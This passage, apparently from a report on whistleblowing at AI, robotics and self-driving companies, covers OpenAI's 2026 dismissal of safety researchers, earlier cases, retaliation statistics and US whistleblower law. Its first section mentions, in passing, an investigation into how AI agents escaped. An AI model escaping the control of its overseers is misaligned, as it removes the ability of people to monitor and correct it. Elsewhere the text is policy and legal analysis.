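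An OpenAI spokesperson said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

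OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In the statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, but it did not publish the evidence.

The information the researchers shared matters more here than what either side has said about motives. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to guard such information because an attacker could use it, but an investigator trying to work out how AI agents escaped would probably need some of it. The instructions Korbak received about METR would help settle whether he exceeded his authority. They would not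 necessarily settle the cases of Wang and Balesni, who may have shared different information with different people.

The public evidence does not yet support Congressman Greg Casar's statement that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers, though he may turn out to be right. Nolan points out that nobody has shown the shared information concerned a safety incident OpenAI was slow to disclose. Charlie Bullock, who works on law and policy at the research group LawAI, withheld judgment on the dismissals and doubted that any law protects a disclosure to a private safety group.

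Balesni's case still closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. Both say they removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders, and OpenAI treated both as having mishandled information. OpenAI can argue that it applied the same rule in 2024 and 2026, while critics can argue that, because safety research depends on outside review, a strict rule on sharing gives the company a ready reason to dismiss researchers it finds difficult. Evidence of what happened to OpenAI staff who shared similar material for other purposes, such as recruiting or sales, would help show which explanation is right.

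### Two earlier cases: Gebru and Jones

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several colleagues about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned that such models pick up prejudice from their training text, use a lot of energy and produce fluent text that people may wrongly trust. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, said the paper left out relevant work and she had submitted it for review too late.

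Gebru replied with a list of conditions and wrote that she would work out a leaving date if Google would not meet them. Google answered that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Whether Gebru resigned or was fired matters because a voluntary resignation is not usually an adverse action. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, which supports Google's version that she resigned, but she had set no date and Google chose one. Google justified her immediate departure by citing an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. An employer accepting a resignation does not need to object to the worker's conduct, so Google's use of the email makes its version harder to believe. AIWI lists policy and structural changes inside Google among the results of the case.

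Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, found late in 2023 that people could get around the safeguards on an OpenAI image model that Microsoft also used. He reported the problem to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn, and says Microsoft's legal department told him to take it down. In early 2024 he wrote to members of Congress, and in March to the US Federal Trade Commission. By then he was warning that Microsoft's own image generator made violent and sexual pictures even from innocent prompts.

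Microsoft said it had internal channels for such concerns, and it blocked some of the prompts Jones had complained about. He kept his job, and AIWI still listed him at Microsoft in March 2026. Public attention may have protected him, because a dismissal right after his letter to regulators would have looked like revenge. His evidence was also unusually easy to check, since anyone with access to the image generator could enter the same prompts and see the results.

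### Anonymous disclosures about staffing and ignored warnings

Most insiders who spoke about AI companies in 2025 and early 2026 did not give their names. AIWI summarises 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, involving Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI.

Several allegations concern staffing and time. OpenAI allegedly disbanded two safety teams in under two years and cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. xAI's safety organisation allegedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Kim, who worked at xAI until September 2025, claimed that the company neglected safety. The staffing figure fits his claim but only weakly corroborates it, because the anonymous source may be one of his former colleagues or may have heard the figure from one.

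The clearest example of an ignored warning also comes from xAI. Its safety staff allegedly told the company they were worried about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and the company allegedly did nothing. According to AIWI, xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material. That allegation is easier to check than most, because the centre records the reports each company files. Separately, Meta allegedly had an internal policy allowing its chatbots to engage with children in a sensual way.

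Other insiders objected to military or government use of AI. In three cases, involving Anthropic, xAI and the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE, they described deployments that went ahead without visible internal oversight. They raised these concerns after the contract or deployment was under way, which left managers little chance to act on them in time.

AIWI drew these summaries from public reporting, and they again leave out the companies' side. Evaluations may also have become shorter because companies automated tests that people used to run by hand, so a few days might cover as much as several months once did. Determining whether safety work shrank would require comparing the tests themselves.

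The disclosures also contain little about retaliation. A source who stays anonymous may never face it, and if the company identifies and dismisses them, the public may not connect the dismissal with the disclosure.

### Why these cases are harder to judge

Aschenbrenner was warning about a theft that might happen, and Kim about a weapon that someone might build with Grok's help. Such warnings can be sensible even if nothing ever goes wrong. But if no harm has occurred, the employer can call them exaggerated, and the worker has no failed part to show, whereas an engineer who finds that a van brakes late can repeat the test. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, gave a broader warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), and no test of a current model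 could settle whether that is true.

Some of these workers' reports were forecasts, but Kim's claim about racial bias can be tested. A researcher could give Grok thousands of pairs of questions that differ only in the racial group they mention, and count how often the answers treat one group worse. The test would have to use the version of Grok that Kim examined, but AI companies replace their models every few months. If xAI kept neither that version nor Kim's results, the court may have to rely on his reports alone.

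Even a clear test result may not amount to a defect, because there is often no agreed limit to compare it with. Vehicle makers have to meet federal standards, but nobody has set a comparable limit on how often a chatbot may give biased answers or how long a company must spend evaluating a new model. Kim's lawyers therefore have to connect poor safeguards with illegality, and they say he warned that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed" future unlawful acts. His allegation about the European tests is easier to judge, because it depends on whether the rules required them for Grok Code 1 and whether Ba tried to avoid them.

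It can be hard to tell a defect report from a policy disagreement. Suppose Beiermeister and her managers had agreed that some teenagers would get past ChatGPT's age check, and had disagreed only about whether the number was acceptable. That would be a policy dispute, and companies are generally free to overrule their executives on policy. If she had found that the check missed far more teenagers than her managers believed, she would have been reporting a defect. One memo can do both. Gebru's paper similarly described known faults in language models and questioned whether companies should keep making them bigger.

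Vehicle and robot cases can have the same problems. Gruendel, for example, was partly warning about homes the robots had not yet entered. But he could point to measured forces, and Javier Medrano could point to a collision in the Tesla case.

A judge can decide why Ba dismissed Kim without deciding whether Grok could help someone build a biological weapon. The science matters more for deciding whether Kim's concern was reasonable, and experts who work on the same models may disagree about that in good faith.

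## How common is retaliation?

Nobody knows how often companies that make AI models or self-driving cars punish staff for reporting hazards. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many people reported a hazard and how many of them their employer then punished. The lawsuits against Tesla, Figure AI and xAI provide a few possible cases of punishment but don't show how many people reported hazards. Published figures for other groups of workers range from about 1 per cent to 79 per cent, largely because they measure different things.

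### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers spent between 1.5 and 3 hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports.

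| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

The figures are ranges because some cases remain unclear from the sources. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 17 of 30 cases and could not rule it out in three more, so the share is between 57 and 67 per cent. The ranges do not include sampling error. With only 30 cases, an ordinary margin of error widens the retaliation range to between about 40 and about 80 per cent.

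Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, contains only people whose reports succeeded, and favours famous cases. They note that some of their patterns match studies without a bias towards fame. For example, whistleblowers tend to turn to more independent outsiders with each further report, and they often have moral motives. But neither pattern concerns retaliation, which is the thing most likely to make a case famous.

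Most cases in the sample also differ from a safety report at a robotics start-up. Only a fifth involved safety violations, the most common industry was intelligence, and the median organisation had about 38,000 employees.

### How publicity inflates the share

Estimates based on publicized cases can greatly overstate how common retaliation is. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who report a hazard, 200 suffer retaliation. If 10 per cent of those 200 cases become public, because the worker sues or calls a journalist, but only 1 per cent of the other 800 do, the public hears of 20 cases with retaliation and 8 without. Retaliation occurs in 71 per cent of those 28 public cases, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

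The distortion depends only on the ratio between the two publicity rates, which here is ten to one. The true odds of retaliation are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them by ten gives odds of 10 to 4 among publicised cases, so 71 per cent of those cases involve retaliation.

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the true rate of retaliation from Beri and Baker's range of 57 to 67 per cent. If retaliation makes a case ten times as likely to reach a public list, the true rate is between 12 and 17 per cent. If it makes a case three times as likely, the true rate is between 30 and 40 per cent. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it could be below one, since a company may pay a worker it has punished to settle quietly. If retaliation halved a case's chance of reaching a public list, the true rate would be above 70 per cent.

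Lawsuits are the most skewed evidence of how common retaliation is, because a test manager who reports a hazard and suffers no retaliation has nothing to sue over. Retaliation suits against makers of robots or self-driving cars therefore can't be used to tell whether the true rate is 2 per cent or 90.

### The AIWI collection

AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has the largest collection of cases from the industry itself. It identified more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies, narrowed them to those about AI safety or the leading AI developers, and has published 22, six of which name the whistleblower. AIWI's *Case Studies* reports that "100% of cases resulted in company impact", but this figure covers only the six named cases.

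That result follows partly from how AIWI chose and scored the cases. It drew them from news articles, company documents and government records, so a warning that a company ignored and no journalist heard about could not be included. AIWI also counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, so almost any case well known enough to make the list would qualify. AIWI says the effectiveness of the changes remains uncertain, but it recommends the collection to insiders deciding whether to speak up, who could easily read the 100 per cent as their chance of success.

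The personal outcomes of the six are more mixed. AIWI says that three founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account, and that Shane Jones still works at Microsoft. Lukasz Krupski won about £10,000 in compensation from his two cases against Tesla but remains unemployed. AIWI sensibly does not calculate a retaliation rate from these six cases.

The 16 anonymous cases can't be used to calculate a rate of retaliation either, because there is no count of the people who reported hazards. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, they come from 30 anonymous cases AIWI tracked between March 2025 and February 2026. Each "case" is in effect a news story, with anything from one source to more than 30 behind it. Some have little to do with a worker reporting a hazard. For example, one is about delays to OpenAI's data centres.

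### What ordinary employees say

A survey can also reach people whose reports never made the news. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US organisation that has surveyed workers since 1994, published its latest American results in January 2025. Of more than 2,800 employees, 46 per cent had seen misconduct in 2023, and 64 per cent of those had reported it. Of the roughly 800 people who reported it, 49 per cent said they had experienced retaliation (ECI, 2025).

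The retaliation rate is similar abroad. ECI's *Global Business Ethics Survey*, which covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries in late 2022 and early 2023, found a median of 46 per cent.

Both surveys measure *perceived* retaliation. ECI asked workers, not employers, so someone who got a poor review for poor work may have sincerely counted it as retaliation. Workers may also miss real retaliation, since they may never learn why a promotion went to someone else. The surveys also cover far more than dangerous products, and the global one asked about 26 kinds of misconduct.

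A bigger reason for caution is how much the American figure moves:

- It was 12 per cent in 2007, as O'Neill and Jones, in *Increasing Levels of Workplace Retaliation Reported in National Survey*, recount.
- It doubled from 22 per cent in 2013 to 44 per cent in the results that ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* announced in 2018.
- It reached 79 per cent in 2020, a figure that EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Workplace Retaliation* (2022) quotes from ECI.
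- It then fell to 49 per cent in 2023.

Managers' behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much. ECI has changed both the companies that collect its data and its questions about retaliation, and it warns readers to be careful when comparing years. New questions might explain the leap to 79 per cent, but they explain the 30-point fall less well, unless ECI changed them again. The surveys support the claim that many American workers who report something feel punished for it, but they probably don't support a more precise claim.

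The *Global Integrity Report*, from the accounting firm EY, found that 16 per cent of employees had faced retaliation for a report or seen someone else suffer for one. That is well below ECI's 49 per cent, but EY's percentage appears to be of employees in general, most of whom may have reported nothing. On the same basis, ECI's American figures give about 14 per cent: 46 per cent saw misconduct, 64 per cent of those reported it and 49 per cent of those felt punished. The two results are close partly by luck, because EY also counted witnesses and surveyed many countries. Even so, the choice of denominator could explain most of the gap between 16 and 49 per cent.

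A third of American workers fear negative consequences if they report misconduct, according to Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), which a law firm commissioned. The survey doesn't measure what happens to workers who report misconduct, though its results may help predict who stays silent.

### Complaints to the Labor Department

OSHA, part of the Labor Department, counts complaints rather than perceptions of retaliation. In fiscal 2025 it received 14,125 complaints and opened cases on 3,352, about a quarter. Some of the others belonged with a different agency. OSHA's latest public breakdown of outcomes by law covers fiscal 2023.

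| Outcome | All laws, fiscal 2023 | Vehicle-defect law, fiscal 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 23 (0.6%) | 0 |
| Settled | 868 (24%) | 8 (24%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59%) | 18 (55%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15%) | 3 (9%) |
| Moved to federal court | 42 (1%) | 4 (12%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 33 |

Fiscal 2023 was a slightly low year for upheld complaints. Over the six years from 2018, OSHA upheld 203 of about 19,000 complaints, or 1.1 per cent.

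OSHA's data for fiscal 2007 showed a favourable outcome for the whistleblower in 21 per cent of closed complaints, nearly all through settlements. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found problems in how OSHA recorded settlements and suggested that the true share might be about 19 per cent. The Labor Department's inspector general then audited complaints under three of the laws. *Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010) reported that 77 per cent were dismissed or withdrawn, 2 per cent were upheld and 21 per cent ended in settlements, which were "generally minimal". As the audit's title suggests, OSHA may have dismissed some valid complaints without investigating them properly.

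OSHA has also lost investigators. Its whistleblower programme had the equivalent of 145 full-time staff in 2023 and 114 in 2025. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that represents employers, says that investigators' caseloads continue to grow.

OSHA docketed only 21 complaints under the vehicle-defect law in the six years to 2023. In 2023 it docketed just one, compared with 361 under the law that protects truck drivers and 3,243 under all laws. The low count could mean that car companies rarely punish engineers who report defects, that few engineers know about the law, or that their lawyers prefer to sue under another one.

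### Why few upheld complaints do not mean little retaliation

Strong complaints may settle, OSHA dismisses some for lateness or scope alone, and workers may withdraw because they have found a new job or run out of money. The table therefore does not show that employers were innocent in 99 per cent of cases.

Even if every investigation were flawless, the share of OSHA complaints upheld would not measure the retaliation rate, which is the share of people reporting hazards who suffer retaliation. People whose reports were well received have no reason to contact OSHA, and those who suffer retaliation may instead take a severance payment and keep quiet, or sue under state law, as Robert Gruendel did in the Figure AI case.

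Of the 1,000 invented people in the earlier example, 200 suffered retaliation. If 30 of them complain to OSHA, along with 10 others who wrongly believe their employers punished them, OSHA receives 40 complaints. In this example, 10 settle, 6 are withdrawn, and OSHA dismisses 23 and upholds one, or 2.5 per cent. A researcher who collected the public cases from the same 1,000 people would find retaliation in 71 per cent of those cases, although the true rate among the 1,000 is 20 per cent.

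OSHA's figures cannot prove that retaliation is common, either. Many of the dismissed complaints were probably wrong, and some employers settle weak claims.

### No rate for AI or autonomous-vehicle companies

None of these sources gives a retaliation rate for AI developers or makers of autonomous vehicles. ECI's headline results group workers by country and place of work. OSHA sorts complaints by law, so its table doesn't distinguish an engineer who tests self-driving software from a mechanic at a car dealer. ECI's most relevant finding is that workers at client sites or changing worksites are far more likely to experience retaliation than office or remote workers. The higher-risk group might include test drivers, but not most AI researchers.

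AIWI is trying to fill part of the gap with an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions are mainly about awareness, obstacles to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. AIWI says it will publish a report. Staff volunteer to take part and need not name their employer. People with a grievance may be more likely to respond and frightened people less likely, and nobody can tell which effect is larger.

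Companies can also resist attempts to collect such data. AIWI told Transformer (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*) that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

Some retaliation may be too slight to appear in any of these counts. An AI company insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected that making an official report would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A worker who faced such consequences might never complain to OSHA or appear on a public list.

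Companies are best placed to calculate the rate of retaliation. A company could take everyone who reported a hazard in a given year and compare their later ratings, pay and departures with those of similar colleagues who reported nothing. It would have to track both groups for at least a year, because ECI's earlier research found that retaliation usually starts within three weeks of a report and can continue for 12 months or longer. The comparison would miss reports that managers never wrote down, and it would work poorly for safety teams, where nearly everyone reports hazards as part of the job.

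## Which general US laws protect people who report product defects?

Private employees who report a dangerous product have no federal protection by default, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Their protection depends more on the product and the employer than on the danger. An engineer who finds a brake fault at a carmaker can use a federal law written for the car industry. If she finds a similar fault in a factory robot, she may have to rely on state law, even if the robot is more likely to hurt someone.

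### Six federal laws

Six federal laws matter most for the makers of cars, robots and aircraft. OSHA takes complaints under all six. The numbers in the table refer to the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes.

| Law | Whose workers it covers | What they may report | Deadline | Worker's route to a jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety (49 U.S.C. 30171) | Vehicle manufacturers, part suppliers, dealerships | Defects, breaches of safety standards, missed recall notices | 180 days | After 210 days without a final decision |
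| Commercial trucks (49 U.S.C. 31105) | Motor carriers, if the worker directly affects vehicle safety | Breaches of truck safety rules | 180 days | After 210 days without a final decision |
| Aviation (49 U.S.C. 42121) | Airlines, certified aircraft makers, their contractors and suppliers | Breaches of aviation safety rules or other federal law | 90 days | None |
| Consumer products (15 U.S.C. 2087) | Manufacturers, private labelers, distributors, retailers | Breaches of product safety law | 180 days | After 210 days without a final decision, or within 90 days of a written determination |
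| Workplace safety (section 11(c)) | Private employers in general | Hazards to workers | 30 days | None; the Labor Department must sue |
| Listed companies (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Listed companies, their consolidated subsidiaries, their contractors | Fraud, breaches of securities rules | 180 days | After 180 days without a final decision |

Five of the six laws use the same standard of proof. The aviation law, reproduced in full in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, contains the contributing-factor test and the employer's same-action defence. The truck law and Sarbanes-Oxley incorporate that test by reference, and the vehicle and consumer product laws repeat its wording. The sixth, section 11(c), forbids an employer to punish a worker "because" of a complaint, which OSHA reads as requiring but-for causation. The van engineer, who had a 60 per cent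 chance of losing her post anyway, would therefore lose under section 11(c) but win under any of the other five that covered her.

A worker who wins under any of these laws can get their job back, with back pay. All but section 11(c) also expressly provide for compensatory damages and legal costs. Section 11(c) lets a court order "all appropriate relief", and the U.S. Department of Labor sought punitive damages under it when it sued the Austin car dealer. The truck law, reproduced in OSHA's *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)*, is the only one of the six that sets an amount for punitive damages, up to $250,000.

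A worker who loses a complaint is likely to pay far more to their own lawyer than to the employer. Under the vehicle, aviation and consumer product laws, the Labor Department can order the worker to pay at most $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, and only if the complaint was frivolous or in bad faith.

### One vehicle complaint, step by step

OSHA's *Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act (MAP-21)* reproduces the statute, which sets out the procedure for vehicle complaints. Suppose the company dismissed the van engineer on 15 June.

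1. She has 180 days from each act of retaliation to complain to the Labor Department. That gives her until 12 December for the dismissal, but only until 19 September for the poor review of 23 March. She files on 1 August, in time for both.
2. The department sends the company her allegations and the substance of her evidence. The company can reply in writing, meet an investigator and present witnesses.
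3. OSHA checks whether her account, on its face, makes the email about the brakes a contributing factor. If not, OSHA must dismiss the complaint without investigating. It must also stop if the company has clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.
4. OSHA has 60 days from receiving the complaint, until 30 September, to investigate and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe her. If there is, it orders the company to reinstate her and pay her back pay and damages.
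5. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. The company must take her back in the meantime, even if it objects.
6. An administrative law judge hears the case. The department must issue its final order within 120 days of the end of the hearing, and the losing side has 60 days to take that order to a federal appeals court.
7. If there is still no final decision by 27 February, 210 days after she filed, she can start again in a federal trial court, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. Either side can demand a jury, and the standard of proof stays the same.

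The periods for the investigation, the objections and the final order add up to 210 days, leaving no time for the hearing. A worker whose case is heavily contested can therefore almost always take it to a jury. But if OSHA dismisses her complaint and she does not object within 30 days, the dismissal becomes final and she can no longer take the case to court.

Immediate reinstatement is the strongest part of the procedure on paper, because a company must employ the engineer even while it contests her complaint. OSHA did not order it in any vehicle case between 2018 and 2023, because it upheld no vehicle complaints.

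The law also does not protect workers who deliberately cause a safety violation without instructions from the company. For example, it would not protect an engineer who switched off a required warning on her own initiative and then reported that it was off.

### Driving software, robotaxi fleets and trucks

The vehicle law covers a "motor vehicle manufacturer, part supplier, or dealership". This plainly includes Tesla, but less clearly includes a company that only writes driving software. The vehicle safety chapter of the U.S. Code (2023) defines a manufacturer as someone who makes or assembles vehicles or vehicle equipment, or imports them for resale. Its section on cash awards for whistleblowers defines a part supplier as a manufacturer of vehicle equipment. NHTSA already treats software as equipment, so a company that sells a driving system to carmakers is probably a part supplier.

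The answer is less clear for a general AI developer whose model a carmaker adapts for driving. The developer could argue that it sells a general tool and that the carmaker turned it into equipment. A worker could reply that a supplier of steel bolts also sells to other industries. The worker's argument is stronger if the developer trained or tested a version for cars.

The vehicle law probably does not protect employees of a company that only buys and runs finished robotaxis, because the company does not make, assemble or import them. Yet these employees may see more faults than anyone at the factory. A company that fits its own sensors or installs its own software looks more like a manufacturer. There have been so few complaints under this law that courts have had little chance to decide when an operator counts as one.

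The law covers a carmaker's employees even if their own job is to run a fleet, so it would cover Javier Medrano, who managed test drivers at Tesla. The content of his report would be a problem, because the chapter defines a defect as a fault in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials, which does not include a shortage of managers. He would have a better claim if he also told Tesla that the software kept making dangerous mistakes. He would also have had to complain to the Labor Department by 28 October 2025, 180 days after his dismissal.

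The truck law is unlikely to help robotaxi staff because it applies to commercial motor vehicles, which generally weigh at least 10,001 pounds or are designed for more than ten people. It could help a safety operator in a self-driving truck. It covers drivers, mechanics, freight handlers and others who directly affect vehicle safety while working for a motor carrier. An engineer at a company that hauls freight in its own self-driving trucks might qualify, but one at a company that only sells software to trucking companies would have to use the vehicle law instead.

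The truck law also protects drivers who refuse to drive because the trip would break a federal safety rule, or because a reasonable person would see a real danger of an accident or injury. In the second case, the driver must first have asked the employer to fix the hazard, without success. A safety operator who walked away from a truck after its software failed to detect a barrier might therefore lose protection, unless the operator had first reported the failure and the employer had not fixed it.

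### Robots and air taxis

Unlike the vehicle law, the consumer product law explicitly covers reports that a worker makes "in the ordinary course of the employee's duties", according to the text in OSHA's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)*. An employer therefore cannot argue that a head of product safety was only doing the job when writing the report. The worker may report to the employer, the federal government or a state attorney general.

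A humanoid robot in a factory is probably not a consumer product. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) limits the term to articles made or distributed for consumers to buy or use, for example at home, at school or in recreation, and excludes articles that companies do not customarily sell to consumers or produce for their use. A robot sold to households to fold laundry would be a consumer product, but the same machine on a car assembly line would not, at least until household sales became customary.

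Robert Gruendel's case at Figure AI falls between the two, because he was testing a robot that the company intended for homes but had not yet put in any. He could argue that a prototype for the home is already a consumer product. But he would also need a reasonable belief that Figure AI was violating a law that the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces. Manufacturers must tell the commission about dangerous defects in products they have distributed, and a company is unlikely to violate that duty over a robot that no consumer has received.

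The workplace safety law fits a factory robot better, since the people standing next to it are workers. But according to OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*, a worker has only 30 days to complain and cannot sue under section 11(c) if the Labor Department decides not to. Gruendel's deadline would have been 2 October 2025, seven weeks before he filed his lawsuit. Because the law concerns danger to employees, it is also well suited to a warning that the robot could fracture a colleague's skull, but not to one about danger to a customer's child.

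The aviation law may leave engineers unprotected early in an aircraft's development. It covers holders of certain certificates, and for aircraft makers and designers OSHA lists type, supplemental type, production and airworthiness certificates. A start-up still developing an air taxi may have no approved design or factory. Its engineers could therefore lack protection during the years they spend testing the flight software, and gain it once the regulator has approved the aircraft.

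Briahna O'Neill, the former software manager at Wisk Aero, might have two ways around this. A prototype's airworthiness certificate may be enough. Wisk may also count as a contractor or supplier of Boeing, its parent company, which makes certified aircraft. To count as a contractor under the law, a company must do safety-sensitive work on an aircraft or its components under a contract with a certificate holder, so O'Neill would need to know how Boeing and Wisk arranged their work.

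Even then, she would have had only 90 days to complain. The National Law Review notes that an administrative law judge decides aviation cases and that the worker has no right to a jury. But the Labor Department must tell the FAA about every complaint, including the allegations and the substance of the evidence, so the regulator learns of the alleged hazard even if the worker never contacted it.

### When a defect becomes fraud

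The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, protects workers at listed companies who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, fraud against shareholders, or a breach of any Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. They can report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

A dangerous product is not in itself fraud. If the van engineer's employer were a listed company, her email about late braking would not qualify on its own, but it might if she added that the company had just told shareholders the van passed every braking test. Safety staff who know about such a statement therefore have a legal reason to mention it in their reports, though they must reasonably believe it was fraudulent.

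According to OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX)* (2018), investigators usually look for a company's annual reports in the SEC's public database to check whether the act covers it. This test rules out many start-ups. Gruendel's warning that a change to the safety plan could look fraudulent was about investors in a private company, and Devin Kim lost his job at xAI about nine months before its parent's planned stock market listing.

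Sarbanes-Oxley is one of the stronger federal laws for the workers it covers. They can take their case to a jury after 180 days, and an employer cannot enforce a private arbitration agreement signed before the dispute began.

### Murray v. UBS and the employer's motive

The leading case on motive also arose under Sarbanes-Oxley. When Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, reported pressure from traders, his supervisor told him not to alienate them and to write what the business wanted. UBS later dismissed Murray, although the supervisor had recently given him a strong review. UBS argued that the word "discriminate" in the statute required Murray to prove hostility towards whistleblowers.

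The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in 2024 for two reasons. To discriminate normally means to treat someone differently, so an employer that treats a worker worse because of a report has discriminated, even if it felt no hostility. The statute also already addresses motive through the same-action defence, which requires the employer to explain its action. Proof of hostility still helps a worker, but it is only one way to show the link between the report and the treatment. Justice Samuel Alito added in a separate opinion that the worker must still show intent to discriminate, meaning that the employer acted partly because of the report.

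The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, then threw out Murray's $903,300 award a second time, by two votes to one, in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The majority objected that this instruction let jurors consider whether whistleblowing generally leads to dismissals, rather than whether it helped cause Murray's.

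The majority also objected to "affect in any way". A company might decide to dismiss an engineer for poor work, and only then ask its lawyers whether her safety report creates a legal risk. The report would have affected how the dismissal happened without helping to cause it, but a jury might still have counted it under the trial judge's wording.

Murray's lawyers counted eight other federal appeals courts that use the broader definition (*Murray v UBS Securities Petition*, 2025). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, so the courts still disagree, and a worker in New York may have to prove more than a worker in California. The Second Circuit limited its ruling to Sarbanes-Oxley, but employers will probably cite it under the vehicle and truck laws, which use the same test.

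The difference between the two definitions will probably affect the outcome of few defect cases. If the van engineer's email lowered her rating, and the rating put her on the dismissal list, the email helped cause her dismissal under either definition. The length of the dispute may matter more to someone deciding whether to report. Murray made his reports in December 2011 and January 2012, and nearly 14 years later he had no final judgment.

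### California

California's Labor Code protects workers in any industry who report suspected violations of the law. Section 1102.5, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), forbids employers to retaliate against a worker who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of federal, state or local law. The worker can report it to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it, and is protected even if making such reports is part of their job. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the most important existing whistleblower law for people at the leading AI companies, because most of those companies are headquartered in California.

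The law also applies if an employer acts because it believes a worker might report something. This could help Kim, who says xAI dismissed him just before he was due to present his safety findings. He would need to show that his supervisor expected the presentation and acted partly for that reason, and that the findings concerned a suspected breach of the law.

That last requirement is the law's main weakness, because a robot can be dangerous without breaking any rule, particularly if nobody has written one for it. The federal vehicle law avoids the problem by protecting reports of defects whether or not they break a rule. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points to other laws that offer broader protection of this kind. Illinois, for example, protects a worker who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and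 specific danger" to employees or the public.

Section 1102.5 does not cover reports to journalists or private safety groups. It also does not stop employers from acting against workers who break trade secret rules. An engineer who sends a regulator a short account of a fault is therefore better protected than one who copies the whole design file.

The standard of proof favours the worker. Section 1102.6 uses the contributing-factor test and the same-action defence, like the federal vehicle law. Some courts used to apply a harder test from discrimination law, but the California Supreme Court rejected it for these claims in 2022, as Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law* explains. A worker has one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*,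 and can also sue in court.

Since January 2024, California law has presumed that an employer who punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report did so because of the report, unless the employer disproves it. The van engineer sent her email on 2 March, so this rebuttable presumption would apply until 31 May. It would cover the poor review in March but not the dismissal in June. She could still argue that the review led to the dismissal, but she would have to prove that link herself.

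The 2023 bill, SB 497, put the presumption of retaliation in section 98.6. It changed section 1102.5 only by making every employer liable for a penalty of up to $10,000, payable to the worker. Section 98.6 protects conduct described in the chapter that contains section 1102.5, so the presumption should extend to whistleblowers. The law firm LCW more cautiously says that section 98.6 covers "certain" whistleblowing, so a careful lawyer would base a claim on both sections.

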